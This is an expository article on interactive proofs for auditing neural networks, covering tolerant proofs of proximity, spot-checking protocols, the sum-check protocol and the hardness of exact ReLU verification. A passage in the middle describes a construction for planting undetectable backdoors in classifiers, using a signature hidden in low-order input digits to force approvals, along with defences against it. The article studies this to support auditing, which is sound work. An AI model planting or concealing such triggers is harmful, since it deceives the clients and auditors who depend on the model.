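# Interactive proofs for verifying properties of neural networks with oracle access to distributions

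## A weak verifier, an untrusted prover and a model reached by queries

An interactive proof is a protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement is true by answering questions, some of which the questioner picks at random. Theorists first developed such protocols for statements about mathematical objects, such as graphs and formulas. More recent work applies them to statements about how machine-learning models, including neural networks, behave on far more inputs than anyone could try.

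Suppose a company claims that its image classifier errs on 5% of the inputs it receives in use, and an auditor wants to check this. The auditor can easily run the classifier, but an expert may need several minutes to decide whether an output is an error, and the auditor can pay for only a few such judgments. The company can pay for many and is willing to share the results, but it profits from a favourable verdict, so the auditor cannot simply trust those results.

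In the language of the field the auditor is the verifier: the trusted party, with limited samples, queries and computing time, that accepts or rejects the claim. The company is the prover: a stronger party that helps the verifier and may lie. A protocol lays down what the verifier does at each step and also prescribes a strategy for the prover. A prover that follows the prescription is the honest prover. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

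- Completeness: when the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- Soundness: when the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever strategy the prover uses.

In *Self-Proving LLMs*, their notes on an MIT lecture, Gozon and Tian (2026) give the textbook definition of an interactive proof, in which the verifier accepts a true claim with probability 1 and a false one with probability at most some small δ. They also explain that the verifier must flip coins because otherwise the prover could predict every question and replace the whole conversation with a single message.

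One example is an interactive proof that two graphs differ, meaning that no renaming of the nodes makes them identical. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles the names of its nodes and sends the result to the prover, which has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover is right with probability 1/2 however much computing it does. In that case, its chance of answering correctly in all of 20 independent rounds is below one in a million.

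So soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power is attainable, and there is a good reason to insist on it even though no company has such power. The auditor's guarantee then depends only on the auditor's own coin flips and samples, and not on a guess about the company's hardware or ingenuity. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, a preprint, go further and let the cheating prover know the entire instance, including the score of the model on every input. What the cheating prover cannot do is foresee the verifier's later random choices or alter the answers that the verifier gets from the model. (The second restriction is a real assumption: an owner who swaps the model after learning the audit set falls outside their framework.)

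The honest prover's work must be limited because somebody has to run it. A protocol that requires the company to score its classifier on every possible image is useless, however little work the auditor does. The classical theory ignored the honest prover's work. *Delegating computation*, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, made it part of the definition by requiring the honest prover to run in polynomial time. In the model-evaluation setting, the honest prover gets only the same kinds of access to data and model as the verifier, and its evaluations count towards the protocol's complexity. These limits apply only when the claim is true, because a cheating prover is not bound by them.

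### Accepting what is nearly true

An auditor who checks a classifier on a few hundred inputs cannot tell an error rate of 5% from one of 5.001%, so we cannot require an exact decision on whether a claim about the classifier is true. Property testing, a branch of computer science, addresses this difficulty. A tester reads a few positions of a large object and must accept objects that have a given property and reject objects that are far from having it. It may accept or reject objects that narrowly miss the property. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026), a preprint, describes proofs of proximity as the corresponding verification problem, with an untrusted prover to help. An interactive proof of proximity is thus an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only part of the input and need only reject inputs that are far from having the property.

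Couteau and colleagues use a tolerant version with two radii, ε_c < ε_f. Write Δ for the distance between the object and the property.

- If Δ ≤ ε_c, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest.
- If Δ > ε_f, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

Between the two radii the protocol guarantees nothing. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the tolerance gap.

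For the claim of a 5% error rate, setting ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.03 gives g = 0.02. A classifier whose true error rate is between 4% and 6% must then pass with probability 2/3, and one whose rate is above 8% or below 2% must fail. Even a classifier that errs on only 1% of inputs fails, because the distance is two-sided. If the company claimed "at most 5%", the property would also include all the lower rates.

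The inner radius exists because the company does not know its own error rate exactly either. With ε_c = 0, the non-tolerant case, the company could count on acceptance only if the true rate exactly equaled the stated one.

Most of the resource requirements depend mainly on g. Theorists state them up to constant factors. O(1/g) means at most some constant times 1/g, Ω(1/g) means at least some constant times 1/g, and Θ(1/g) means both. A tilde, as in Õ(1/g), also hides logarithmic factors. At g = 0.02, 1/g is 50 and 1/g² is 2,500, and much of the work on averages tries to reduce the verifier's requirements from about 1/g² to about 1/g.

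These ideas developed over more than three decades. In 1985 László Babai, and independently Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, introduced interactive proofs. Property testing followed in the 1990s. In *Fast approximate PCPs* (journal version 2004), Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld studied when a prover can help a verifier that only needs an approximately correct answer. Their verifiers can confirm, for example, that a graph has a large cut in far less time than it takes to read the graph. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson (2013) named these proofs in *Interactive proofs of proximity* and required the verifier's queries, its computation and the communication all to be sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the input. Goldreich (2026), in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, calls that paper pivotal to the study of such proofs. In 2018 Chiesa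 and Gur replaced the input string with an unknown probability distribution from which the verifier can only draw samples. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) then applied interactive proofs to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, which appeared at a conference in January 2021.

### Distance and sample size

For strings of zeros and ones, the usual distance is the share of positions in which two strings differ. Distributions need something else, and the standard choice is total variation distance: the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions D and D′ on a finite set it equals

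TV(D, D′) = ½ · Σ |D(x) − D′(x)|, summed over all outcomes x.

For a yes-or-no score, total variation distance is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If one classifier errs with probability 5% and another with probability 8%, the distributions of their error indicators (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) are at distance ½ · (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. The radii in the example above can therefore be read as percentage points.

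How many evaluations would the auditor need without any help? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. Let m independent scores, each between 0 and 1, have true mean μ and observed average μ̂. Then for every t > 0

Pr[ |μ̂ − μ| > t ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²).

Suppose the auditor wants to be within one percentage point of the true error rate with 95% probability. Setting t = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives m = ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400 evaluations. At five minutes of expert time each, they would take about 1,500 hours. The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs. It is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error, so an auditor who wants to be within half a percentage point needs four times as many.

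The inequality is pessimistic when errors are rare, because it ignores how little the scores vary when nearly all of them are 0. At a 5% error rate, a normal approximation lowers the requirement to about 1,800. In both calculations, the requirement depends quadratically on the precision.

Hoeffding's inequality also shows how repetition improves on the constants 2/3 and 1/3. If the verifier runs a protocol 83 times and takes the majority verdict, the one-sided form bounds the chance of a wrong verdict by exp(−83/18), just under 1%. A cheating prover gains nothing by adapting its lies to earlier runs if the verifier uses fresh randomness and samples each time, because the bound of 1/3 then holds for every new run regardless of the history. The preprint *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) establishes this kind of sequential repetition for proofs about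 distributions.

### What the parties can reach, and what it costs

Collecting an input and scoring a model's output on it often require very different amounts of resources, so Couteau and colleagues count them separately. They also distinguish two ways of obtaining inputs.

Black-box sampling means drawing a fresh, independent input from the distribution D without being able to choose or inspect the randomness used to generate it. It models the collection of real-world data, such as recorded conversations between users and a chatbot, or student records from universities. Real data collection rarely meets these conditions, and model owners have been known to tune their models to the specific data used in an evaluation. The theory rules out such tuning by assuming that the verifier collects its sample after training ends and that the model does not change afterwards.

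Chosen-randomness sampling, also called gray-box sampling, means running a data generator on a random seed that the caller picks. The generator is a fixed function G from strings of R bits to inputs, and a uniformly random seed yields an input distributed according to D. Synthetic test data can be sampled this way. Unlike black-box sampling, this lets the verifier send a short seed instead of the input itself, and it turns the whole population into a list of 2^R entries, any of which either party can look up. To keep the company from steering the choice, the parties can derive the seeds from a public value that nobody knows in advance, such as the result of a lottery drawn after the model is final.

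A result about generated inputs does not automatically hold for real ones. If the generator's distribution is within total variation distance τ of the real one, the two error rates differ by at most τ. With τ = 0.02, an error rate within 3 percentage points of 5% on synthetic images means a rate between 0 and 10% on real ones. The protocols do not establish τ. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that showing that a generator is faithful is a separate statistical problem and may itself take many samples.

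Once the verifier has an input x, it can evaluate f(x) = φ(x, M(x)), which means running the model M on x and scoring the output by a rule φ. For the classifier, f(x) is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The rule may be a line of code that compares the output with a stored label, a person's judgment of whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, or a physical measurement, so one evaluation can take almost no effort or an hour of skilled work. The verifier chooses where to evaluate but sees only the answers, like a customer who uses a model over the internet. When people do the scoring, the company and the auditor may disagree about an ambiguous output even though both follow the same written instructions, so a protocol that requires their scores to match exactly may reject an honest company's true claim.

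Having the weights is a stronger form of access than querying the model. A verifier that has them, because the developer released them or a regulator demanded a copy, can run the model without the owner's cooperation and can write out the entire computation as a circuit, which some protocols require. The weights help less with the 5% claim, because they contain neither the distribution of inputs in use nor the correct labels. The auditor still has to draw labelled samples and score the model on them.

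These protocols use five resources: samples, evaluations, bits of communication, rounds (a round is a message and its reply) and computing time. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) considers proofs of proximity in which the verifier samples from an unknown distribution, and requires the verifier's queries, samples and running time, as well as the communication, to be sublinear in the input length. For a neural network, the input is the complete table of its scores, which has about 18 billion billion entries for a model that takes just 64 bits. Sublinearity alone is therefore a weak requirement, and the dependence on g matters more. A protocol is doubly sublinear when the honest prover also reads only a small part of the table.

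### Three kinds of claim

The 5% claim concerns one model's error rate on one distribution, and its truth can change with either. The same classifier could err on 5% of the scans from one hospital and 12% of those from another. An auditor with enough money could check the claim alone, using Hoeffding's inequality. The prover makes the check cheaper by doing most of the evaluations and letting the auditor recheck a few. The claim can be true of a bad model, and it doesn't establish whether any single answer is correct. Gozon and Tian give the example of a patient facing a risky operation who knows that one in a hundred patients dies, but cares mostly about whether she will.

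A different kind of claim compares the model with others. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a set of lecture slides, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can test the 80%. Whether 80% is any good depends on what other models could have achieved on the same data, and no amount of testing this one model will reveal that. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with a model that errs 15% of the time, which may be superb or very poor for its class. The claim they want to verify is

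L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε,

where L_D(h) is the error rate of the model h under the distribution D and L_D(H) is the lowest error rate in a class H of models. The left side is easy to estimate from samples and the right side is hard, and verifying the inequality with a prover's help is called PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). A cryptographic proof that the seller carried out the promised training would not settle it, they point out, since the seller may have trained on skewed data, and even flawless training can produce a poor model.

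The remaining kind concerns how the model's answers relate to one another. Suppose a network puts the probability of rain tomorrow at 0.6, the probability of a traffic jam given rain at 0.5, and the probability of both at 0.5. The first two answers imply that the third should be 0.3, so we can tell without weather data that at least one answer is wrong. Consistent answers, however, can still describe the world badly. Checking these three answers takes one multiplication, but a network can give such probabilities for exponentially many combinations of events. The verifier must then determine whether the conditional probabilities are compatible, meaning that a single joint distribution could have produced them all.

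## What is hard to verify about a network without a prover

Safety claims are often stricter than a limit on the error rate. For example, a collision-avoidance network should never steer towards the other aircraft, for any sensor input. An auditor without a prover struggles to verify such a claim even with access to all the weights.

### Searching for one bad input

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each node adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with 0. A property consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, both defined by linear inequalities. The auditor wants to know whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output.

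This problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most theorists believe none exists. Guy Katz and colleagues claimed the result for neural networks in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

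The hardness half translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three variables or negated variables be true. The question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint, gives a compact construction. Each variable gets one input z, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and two signals:

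- "true" signal: 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)
- "false" signal: 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The signals are 1 and 0 when z = 1, and 0 and 1 when z = 0. For each clause, the network adds the three signals to get s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which on binary inputs is 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The output node adds these values, so it counts the satisfied clauses. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the network output m.

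The proof has to handle fractional inputs, because a variable that is half true and half false might satisfy clauses that no true-or-false assignment can. In the construction above, at most one of the two signals is positive (at z = 0.7 they are 0.4 and 0), and rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The 2017 proof failed because a component meant to force every input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between.

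The other half of the proof requires a short certificate that a bad input exists. Sälzer and Lange use a list of which ReLU nodes are active and which output 0. They don't use the bad input itself because the original argument did not limit how many digits it could have. For a given list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming either finds a bad input that matches the list or shows that there is none. Trying every list gives a slow but exact algorithm. With 30 ReLU nodes, there are about a billion lists.

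A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network once. No short certificate is known in general for the absence of bad inputs. The auditor can rule out every possible input one by one, or hope that a faster argument works for the network at hand. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. If every safe network also had a short certificate of safety, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

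Verification can be hard even for very restricted networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding an input with output 0 is NP-complete even when the network takes a single number between 0 and 1 and no layer has more than four nodes. In the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that even after small random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all the resulting networks, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. These are all worst-case results. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and exact verifiers do succeed on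 many networks of moderate size.

### Computing an exact probability

An auditor may accept a few bad inputs and ask how likely they are, but computing that probability exactly is harder still. In Wurm's network, the number of binary inputs with output m equals the number of satisfying assignments of the formula. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the probability of output m is this number divided by 2^n, so computing the probability also gives the number of satisfying assignments. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is among the hardest problems in #P, the class of such counting problems.

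*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete when inputs are restricted to a finite grid. It also gives an exact algorithm, which uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains both safe and unsafe inputs, splits the region in half if it does, and repeats until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On a toy network with two inputs, the algorithm finds 8,951 unsafe points out of 10,201, a violation rate of 87.7%. It takes too long on moderately large networks, so the paper also gives an approximate method with a probabilistic guarantee.

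The problem is hard because it requires the exact probability. Random testing can estimate that probability, as in the audit of the 5% claim, but it cannot distinguish zero from 1 in 2^n.

### Failures that queries miss

Now take away the weights and let the auditor only query the network. Suppose it fails on one input in a million and the auditor runs 10,000 random tests. The chance that at least one test hits a failure is

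1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01.

Suppose a network fails on one input in a million, and an auditor tests it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the distribution. The audit will find no errors 99 times out of 100. The auditor would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If all 10,000 tests are clean, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could meet that bound and still fail about 30,000 times a day.

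Choosing queries carefully helps if the auditor knows something about where failures occur, but it may not help at all against an adversary who hides them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

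When the auditor can only query the classifier, their construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether certain low-order digits of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original. To find even one input on which the two classifiers differ, the auditor would have to forge a signature. The theorem therefore assumes that signatures cannot be forged efficiently. Some signature scheme has this property if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which most of cryptography also requires.

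Someone who reads this classifier's code might notice the signature check. The paper has a different construction for the case where an auditor holds the weights and the training data, but it covers only particular training methods. One is Random Fourier Features, which fits a simple classifier on top of randomly drawn features. The attacker follows the prescribed training and tampers only with the random draws. Telling the tampered network from a clean one would require solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random features rests on the assumed hardness of Sparse PCA, a problem about finding hidden structure in noisy data. These theorems do not cover a large language model trained in the usual way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes the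 stronger claim that there are backdoors that no detector can find, however much computing power it has.

The backdoor does not affect the 5% claim about the error rate, because inputs with a valid signature almost never occur by chance. It does invalidate claims about every input, such as robustness to small changes. Wurm studies the worst-case complexity of such claims by asking whether a network has a trigger, drawn from a finite alphabet, that works across all the inputs in question. This problem is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Unless the hierarchy collapses, an auditor could not solve it with polynomially many calls to a solver that instantly answers ordinary robustness questions. Wurm notes that neither result implies the other, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can have many easy instances, while the cryptographic result concerns one planted construction.

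The first of two kinds of reply comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues themselves, who suggest that the client supply the random draws and demand a proof that the firm ran the agreed training with them. This is already an interactive proof. It also requires the client to know which training procedure to ask for, and a client who pays for the firm's expertise doesn't know that.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors without looking for them, using an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the method picks a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. It repeats this with new values of u and takes the majority answer. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for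 one particular pair (x, y) gains nothing, because the method almost never queries P on that pair. The method needs only queries to the suspect model, but the true labels must lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). Nobody has shown that the labels of medical scans or loan applications have such structure, and the paper describes its evidence for practical use as preliminary.

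### What general impossibility theorems assume

Agarwal (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from these facts, arguing in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be at once sound (never certifies a misaligned system), complete (never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (runs in polynomial time). Part of the argument restates that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard and adds that verification is undecidable (no algorithm solves it) for architectures that can run arbitrary programs. The NP-hardness part assumes that P ≠ NP, that the property covers every input, and that the verifier must be exactly right about every network without help.

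The rest of the argument is that a fast verifier examines only finitely many inputs, and an aligned and a misaligned system can agree on all of them. This is correct for a verifier limited to queries, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself. In the paper's own example, a classifier outputs 1 when x > θ, for x between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same answers outside the interval between those values, but a verifier that has the parameters can read θ directly. Even a verifier limited to queries can distinguish these two classifiers with a single query at x = 0.05. The paper's lower bound avoids this by choosing the alignment boundary after the verifier has fixed its queries. The condition θ ≤ 0.05 also means that the classifier outputs 1 on at least 95% of the interval from 0 to 1, which is a claim about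 an average that random sampling can check with a tolerance gap. Agarwal concedes that such probabilistic guarantees remain possible.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden nodes. Interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method, certified boxes covering up to 49% of the target region but was inconclusive on the largest boxes. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the theorem. But 32 nodes divide a plane into at most 529 pieces on which the network is linear, so an exact check needs at most 529 small linear programs. The experiment shows a limitation of the method, whose intervals are loose.

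Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, another preprint, study agents that ask a computer to run programs. Such an agent might run a harmless program p and then, if p ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether p finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. The paper's theorem assumes that running time, the size of stored values or the length of the agent's context is unlimited.

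With all three bounded, and with a list of dangerous programs that a computer can check, safety becomes decidable. It is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A verifier that can only query the agent does worse. Franco and Gershenson build an agent that passes through every possible context before repeating one. If the context holds L entries, each a number from 0 to B, a verifier that is always right needs at least (B + 1)^L + L − 1 calls. For 20 binary entries, that is 1,048,595 calls, and each additional entry roughly doubles the number.

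Neither paper gives its verifier a prover. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE. The bounded safety problem that the title says "cannot be verified" therefore has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier, as long as the verifier knows the agent's description and someone can do the prover's computation. Proving that a ReLU network has no bad input is in coNP, which PSPACE contains, so this problem also has an interactive proof. The undecidable cases have no interactive proof with a single prover.

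Average-case claims can also be checked without a prover. Franco and Gershenson discuss calling an agent safe if, on inputs from a given distribution, it makes a dangerous request within h steps with probability below ε. Sampling can test this property. They point out that it gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the input. They suggest measuring how hard a dangerous input is to construct, but the number of candidates to check then grows exponentially with the required difficulty.

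### Counting with a prover's help

Shamir's theorem builds on the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced, also in 1990. The protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a polynomial's values at exponentially many points add up to a claimed total. If the polynomial is 1 on the inputs a network accepts and 0 on the others, the total is the number of accepted inputs. If it is 1 only on bad inputs and 0 on the rest, a total of zero means that there are no bad inputs.

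Take a small alarm network with three binary inputs:

M(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2).

It outputs 1 if the first sensor fires or if the other two both fire, and 0 otherwise. On binary inputs it agrees with the polynomial

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + (1 − x₁)·x₂·x₃.

The prover claims that the network accepts 5 of the 8 inputs. Both parties calculate modulo a prime, here 101, so −4 means 97. The prime has to exceed the number of inputs, because otherwise a nonzero count could equal 0 modulo the prime. In each round, the prover sums p over the binary values of all later variables and sends the resulting polynomial in one variable X. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then replaces X with a random number.

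| Round | Honest prover sends | Verifier's check | Random number | New claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 + 3X | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 − 2X | 6 + 4 = 10 | 5 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 − 10X | 3 + (−7) = −4 | 2 | −17 |

At the end the verifier computes p(3, 5, 2) = 3 + (−2)·5·2 = −17 for itself. The numbers match and it accepts.

If the prover falsely claims 6, it can't send 1 + 3X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so it sends another line, say 1 + 4X. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random number hits that point with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise, the prover is left with another false claim. If the number is 3, for example, the prover has to defend 13 when the true value is 10. It has two more chances to escape, each with probability at most 1/101, and if both fail, the last check exposes the lie. A lie therefore succeeds with probability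 at most 3/101, or about one in 10^18 with a prime near 2^61. With n inputs, the protocol takes n rounds and one evaluation of p, while direct counting takes 2^n evaluations.

For that one evaluation, the verifier needs a description of the network, such as its weights, from which it can compute p. If it queries the network itself at (3, 5, 2), it gets ReLU(12) − ReLU(11) = 1 instead of −17, because M and p agree only on binary inputs. No protocol lets a verifier that can only query the network rule out a single hidden failure. If the network fails on one random input out of N, a cheating prover can behave exactly as it would for the same network without the failure, and a verifier that makes q queries notices the difference with probability at most q/N.

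Larger networks are much harder to turn into polynomials. The usual method is to write the computation as operations on bits and replace "a and b" with the product ab. Each layer of operations can double the degree, so 40 layers may produce a degree of 2^40, about a trillion. Adding a variable for every operation and summing over those as well avoids this, but a network with a billion bit operations then requires a sum over more than a billion variables, and the proof takes one round per variable. If a person judges the outputs, that judgment can't be written as a polynomial at all.

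The protocol as described also weights all inputs equally. To verify a distribution-weighted average, the verifier needs a polynomial for the probabilities too. This polynomial is easy to write for independent bits, since a bit that equals 1 with probability q contributes the factor qx + (1 − q)(1 − x). Nobody has such a formula for hospital scans. For synthetic scans, the parties can include the generator in the computation and sum over its seeds.

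Finally, the honest prover has to do the counting, and computing its first message directly means evaluating the network on all 2^n inputs. For 64 input bits, at a billion evaluations per second, that takes about 585 years, and a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits. Better algorithms help on particular networks, but an efficient honest prover for the absence of bad inputs is unlikely in general. If the prover needed only polynomial time and knew nothing about the network that the verifier did not, the verifier could run both sides of the protocol itself, which would give an efficient randomized algorithm for an NP-complete problem.

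## Verifying an average over an unknown distribution

In the sum-check protocol, the honest prover has to evaluate the network on every possible input because the verifier wants an exact count. A verifier that checks a claimed error rate of 5% allows a tolerance gap, so a sample of inputs is enough, and the prover only has to score the sample. Couteau and colleagues work out how much such a prover can save the verifier. Their results, in a preprint of September 2026, concern the distribution-weighted average

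μ = E[f(X)], with X drawn from D,

where f is the evaluation function. Neither party knows the distribution D. For the classifier, μ is the error rate. (Many other audit metrics are averages of this kind, or combinations of a few of them.) The company claims that μ equals some number σ. As before, the verifier has to accept when μ is within ε_c of σ and reject when it is more than ε_f away, and g = ε_f − ε_c.

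### Spot-checking

The simplest protocol lets the company do the scoring and then rechecks a little of it.

1. The auditor draws m inputs from D and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs the classifier on all of them, scores the outputs and returns the m scores.
3. The auditor rejects if the average of these scores is more than ε_c + g/2 away from σ.
4. Otherwise the auditor picks k positions at random, scores those inputs itself and rejects if any of its scores differs from the company's.

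The company has to return the scores before it learns which positions the auditor will check. The protocol also assumes that both parties give the same output the same score, though Couteau and colleagues have another version that tolerates an average disagreement below g/2.

Take the 5% claim with ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.03, so that g = 0.02. The sample has to represent the population well: its true average should lie within g/4, or half a percentage point, of μ, except with some small probability δ. Setting t = g/4 in Hoeffding's inequality gives

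m = 8 · ln(2/δ) / g².

For δ = 1/6 this is 8 · ln(12) / 0.0004, or about 49,700 images.

Step 3 accepts any reported error rate between 3% and 7%. If the true rate is between 4% and 6%, the rate in the sample is between 3.5% and 6.5% with probability at least 5/6. An honest company then passes step 3, and it never fails step 4.

Now suppose the true rate is above 8%. With probability at least 5/6, more than 7.5% of the sampled images are errors. The company has to report at most 7%, so it must lie about more than 0.5% of the images, which means at least 249 of them. A random check misses these lies with probability below 0.995, and k checks all miss them with probability below 0.995^k. This falls below 1/6 at k = 358, so about 360 checks suffice. An unlucky sample adds at most another 1/6, so the auditor accepts the false claim with probability at most 1/3. The same argument covers true rates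 below 2%, with the company inventing errors instead of hiding them.

The number of checks grows only as 1/g because a dishonest company has to falsify a share of the scores proportional to g, here g/4. The sample has to be much larger, of order 1/g², because it is used to estimate the average.

### When the prover's help is worth having

Working alone, the auditor could score a random sample and accept if the observed rate is between 3% and 7%. For the same error probability of 1/3, Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.01 then requires ln(6) / 0.0002, or about 9,000 evaluations, so 360 checks look like a 25-fold saving.

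This comparison is misleading because the figure of 9,000 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which overestimates the evaluations needed. As before, the bound is loose because errors are rare, and here also because the permitted error probability is as large as 1/3. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution shows that 250 evaluations are enough if the auditor accepts whenever it finds between 7 and 17 errors. So an auditor working alone needs fewer evaluations than the 360 spot checks, and it doesn't need the other 49,000 or so images.

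The table repeats the comparison for two other claims. The sharper figures for these two come from a normal approximation.

| Claim | Radii | Spot checks | Unaided, by Hoeffding | Unaided, sharper | Inputs the prover scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.01 and 0.03 | 360 | 9,000 | 250 | 49,700 |
| 50% | 0.01 and 0.03 | 360 | 9,000 | 800 | 49,700 |
| 5% | 0.001 and 0.003 | 3,600 | 900,000 | 15,000 | 5 million |

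An auditor working alone needs a number of evaluations roughly proportional to σ(1 − σ)/g², where σ(1 − σ) is the variance of a single score. With a prover, the number of spot checks is proportional to 1/g. The prover therefore clearly reduces the auditor's work only when g is much smaller than σ(1 − σ). For the 5% claim, σ(1 − σ) is 0.0475, only about 2.4 times the gap of 0.02. If the gap were 0.002, the auditor would make about a quarter as many evaluations with the prover's help as it would alone.

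The protocol's constants are also pessimistic. In a sample of 49,700 images, the observed rate is within 0.3 percentage points of the true one more than 99% of the time. The auditor can then narrow step 3 to reported rates between 3.7% and 6.3%. A company with a true rate of 8% would have to lie about 1.4% of the images, and 80 checks would be enough. A sample of 10,000 images, with step 3 adjusted to match and 115 checks, would also be enough. At five minutes per judgment, the smaller sample saves the auditor about 11 hours compared with working alone, but takes the company more than 800 hours.

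That is a poor tradeoff for a single audit of one claim at this precision. It improves if the company has to score the images anyway, if several auditors can use the same scores, or if the auditor requires much more precision.

### Replacing the scores with a count

Couteau and colleagues note that spot-checking already uses an asymptotically optimal number of evaluations for both parties. Their protocol, Sample-And-Verify, reduces communication instead. In spot-checking, the company returns one bit for every sampled input, so its message has about 1/g² bits. Sample-And-Verify reduces this to about 1/g bits, up to logarithmic factors.

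The simplest case to describe is a long table of n zeros and ones in which both parties can look up any entry. The prover claims that a fraction σ of the entries are ones.

1. The verifier sends a short description of m positions in the table, with m of order 1/g².
2. The prover looks up these positions and sends only the number W of ones among them.
3. The verifier rejects if W/m is more than ε_c + g/4 away from σ.
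4. The parties run a subprotocol that checks the count W. It must reject, with high probability, if W/m differs from the true share of ones in the sample by more than g/4.

Listing m independent positions in step 1 would require a long message, so the verifier uses pairwise independent positions instead. Each position is uniformly random, and any two are independent, though three or more may not be. When n is a power of two, the verifier can treat the positions as elements of a finite field with n elements. It sends two random elements α and β, and the j-th position is αj + β. This takes 2·log₂(n) bits however large m is.

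Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to such positions, but Chebyshev's does, because the variance of an average depends only on pairs of terms. The variance is at most 1/(4m), so the sample average is off by more than g/4 with probability at most 4/(mg²). For g = 0.02 and a failure probability of 1/6, this bound requires m = 60,000, compared with 49,700 under Hoeffding's inequality.

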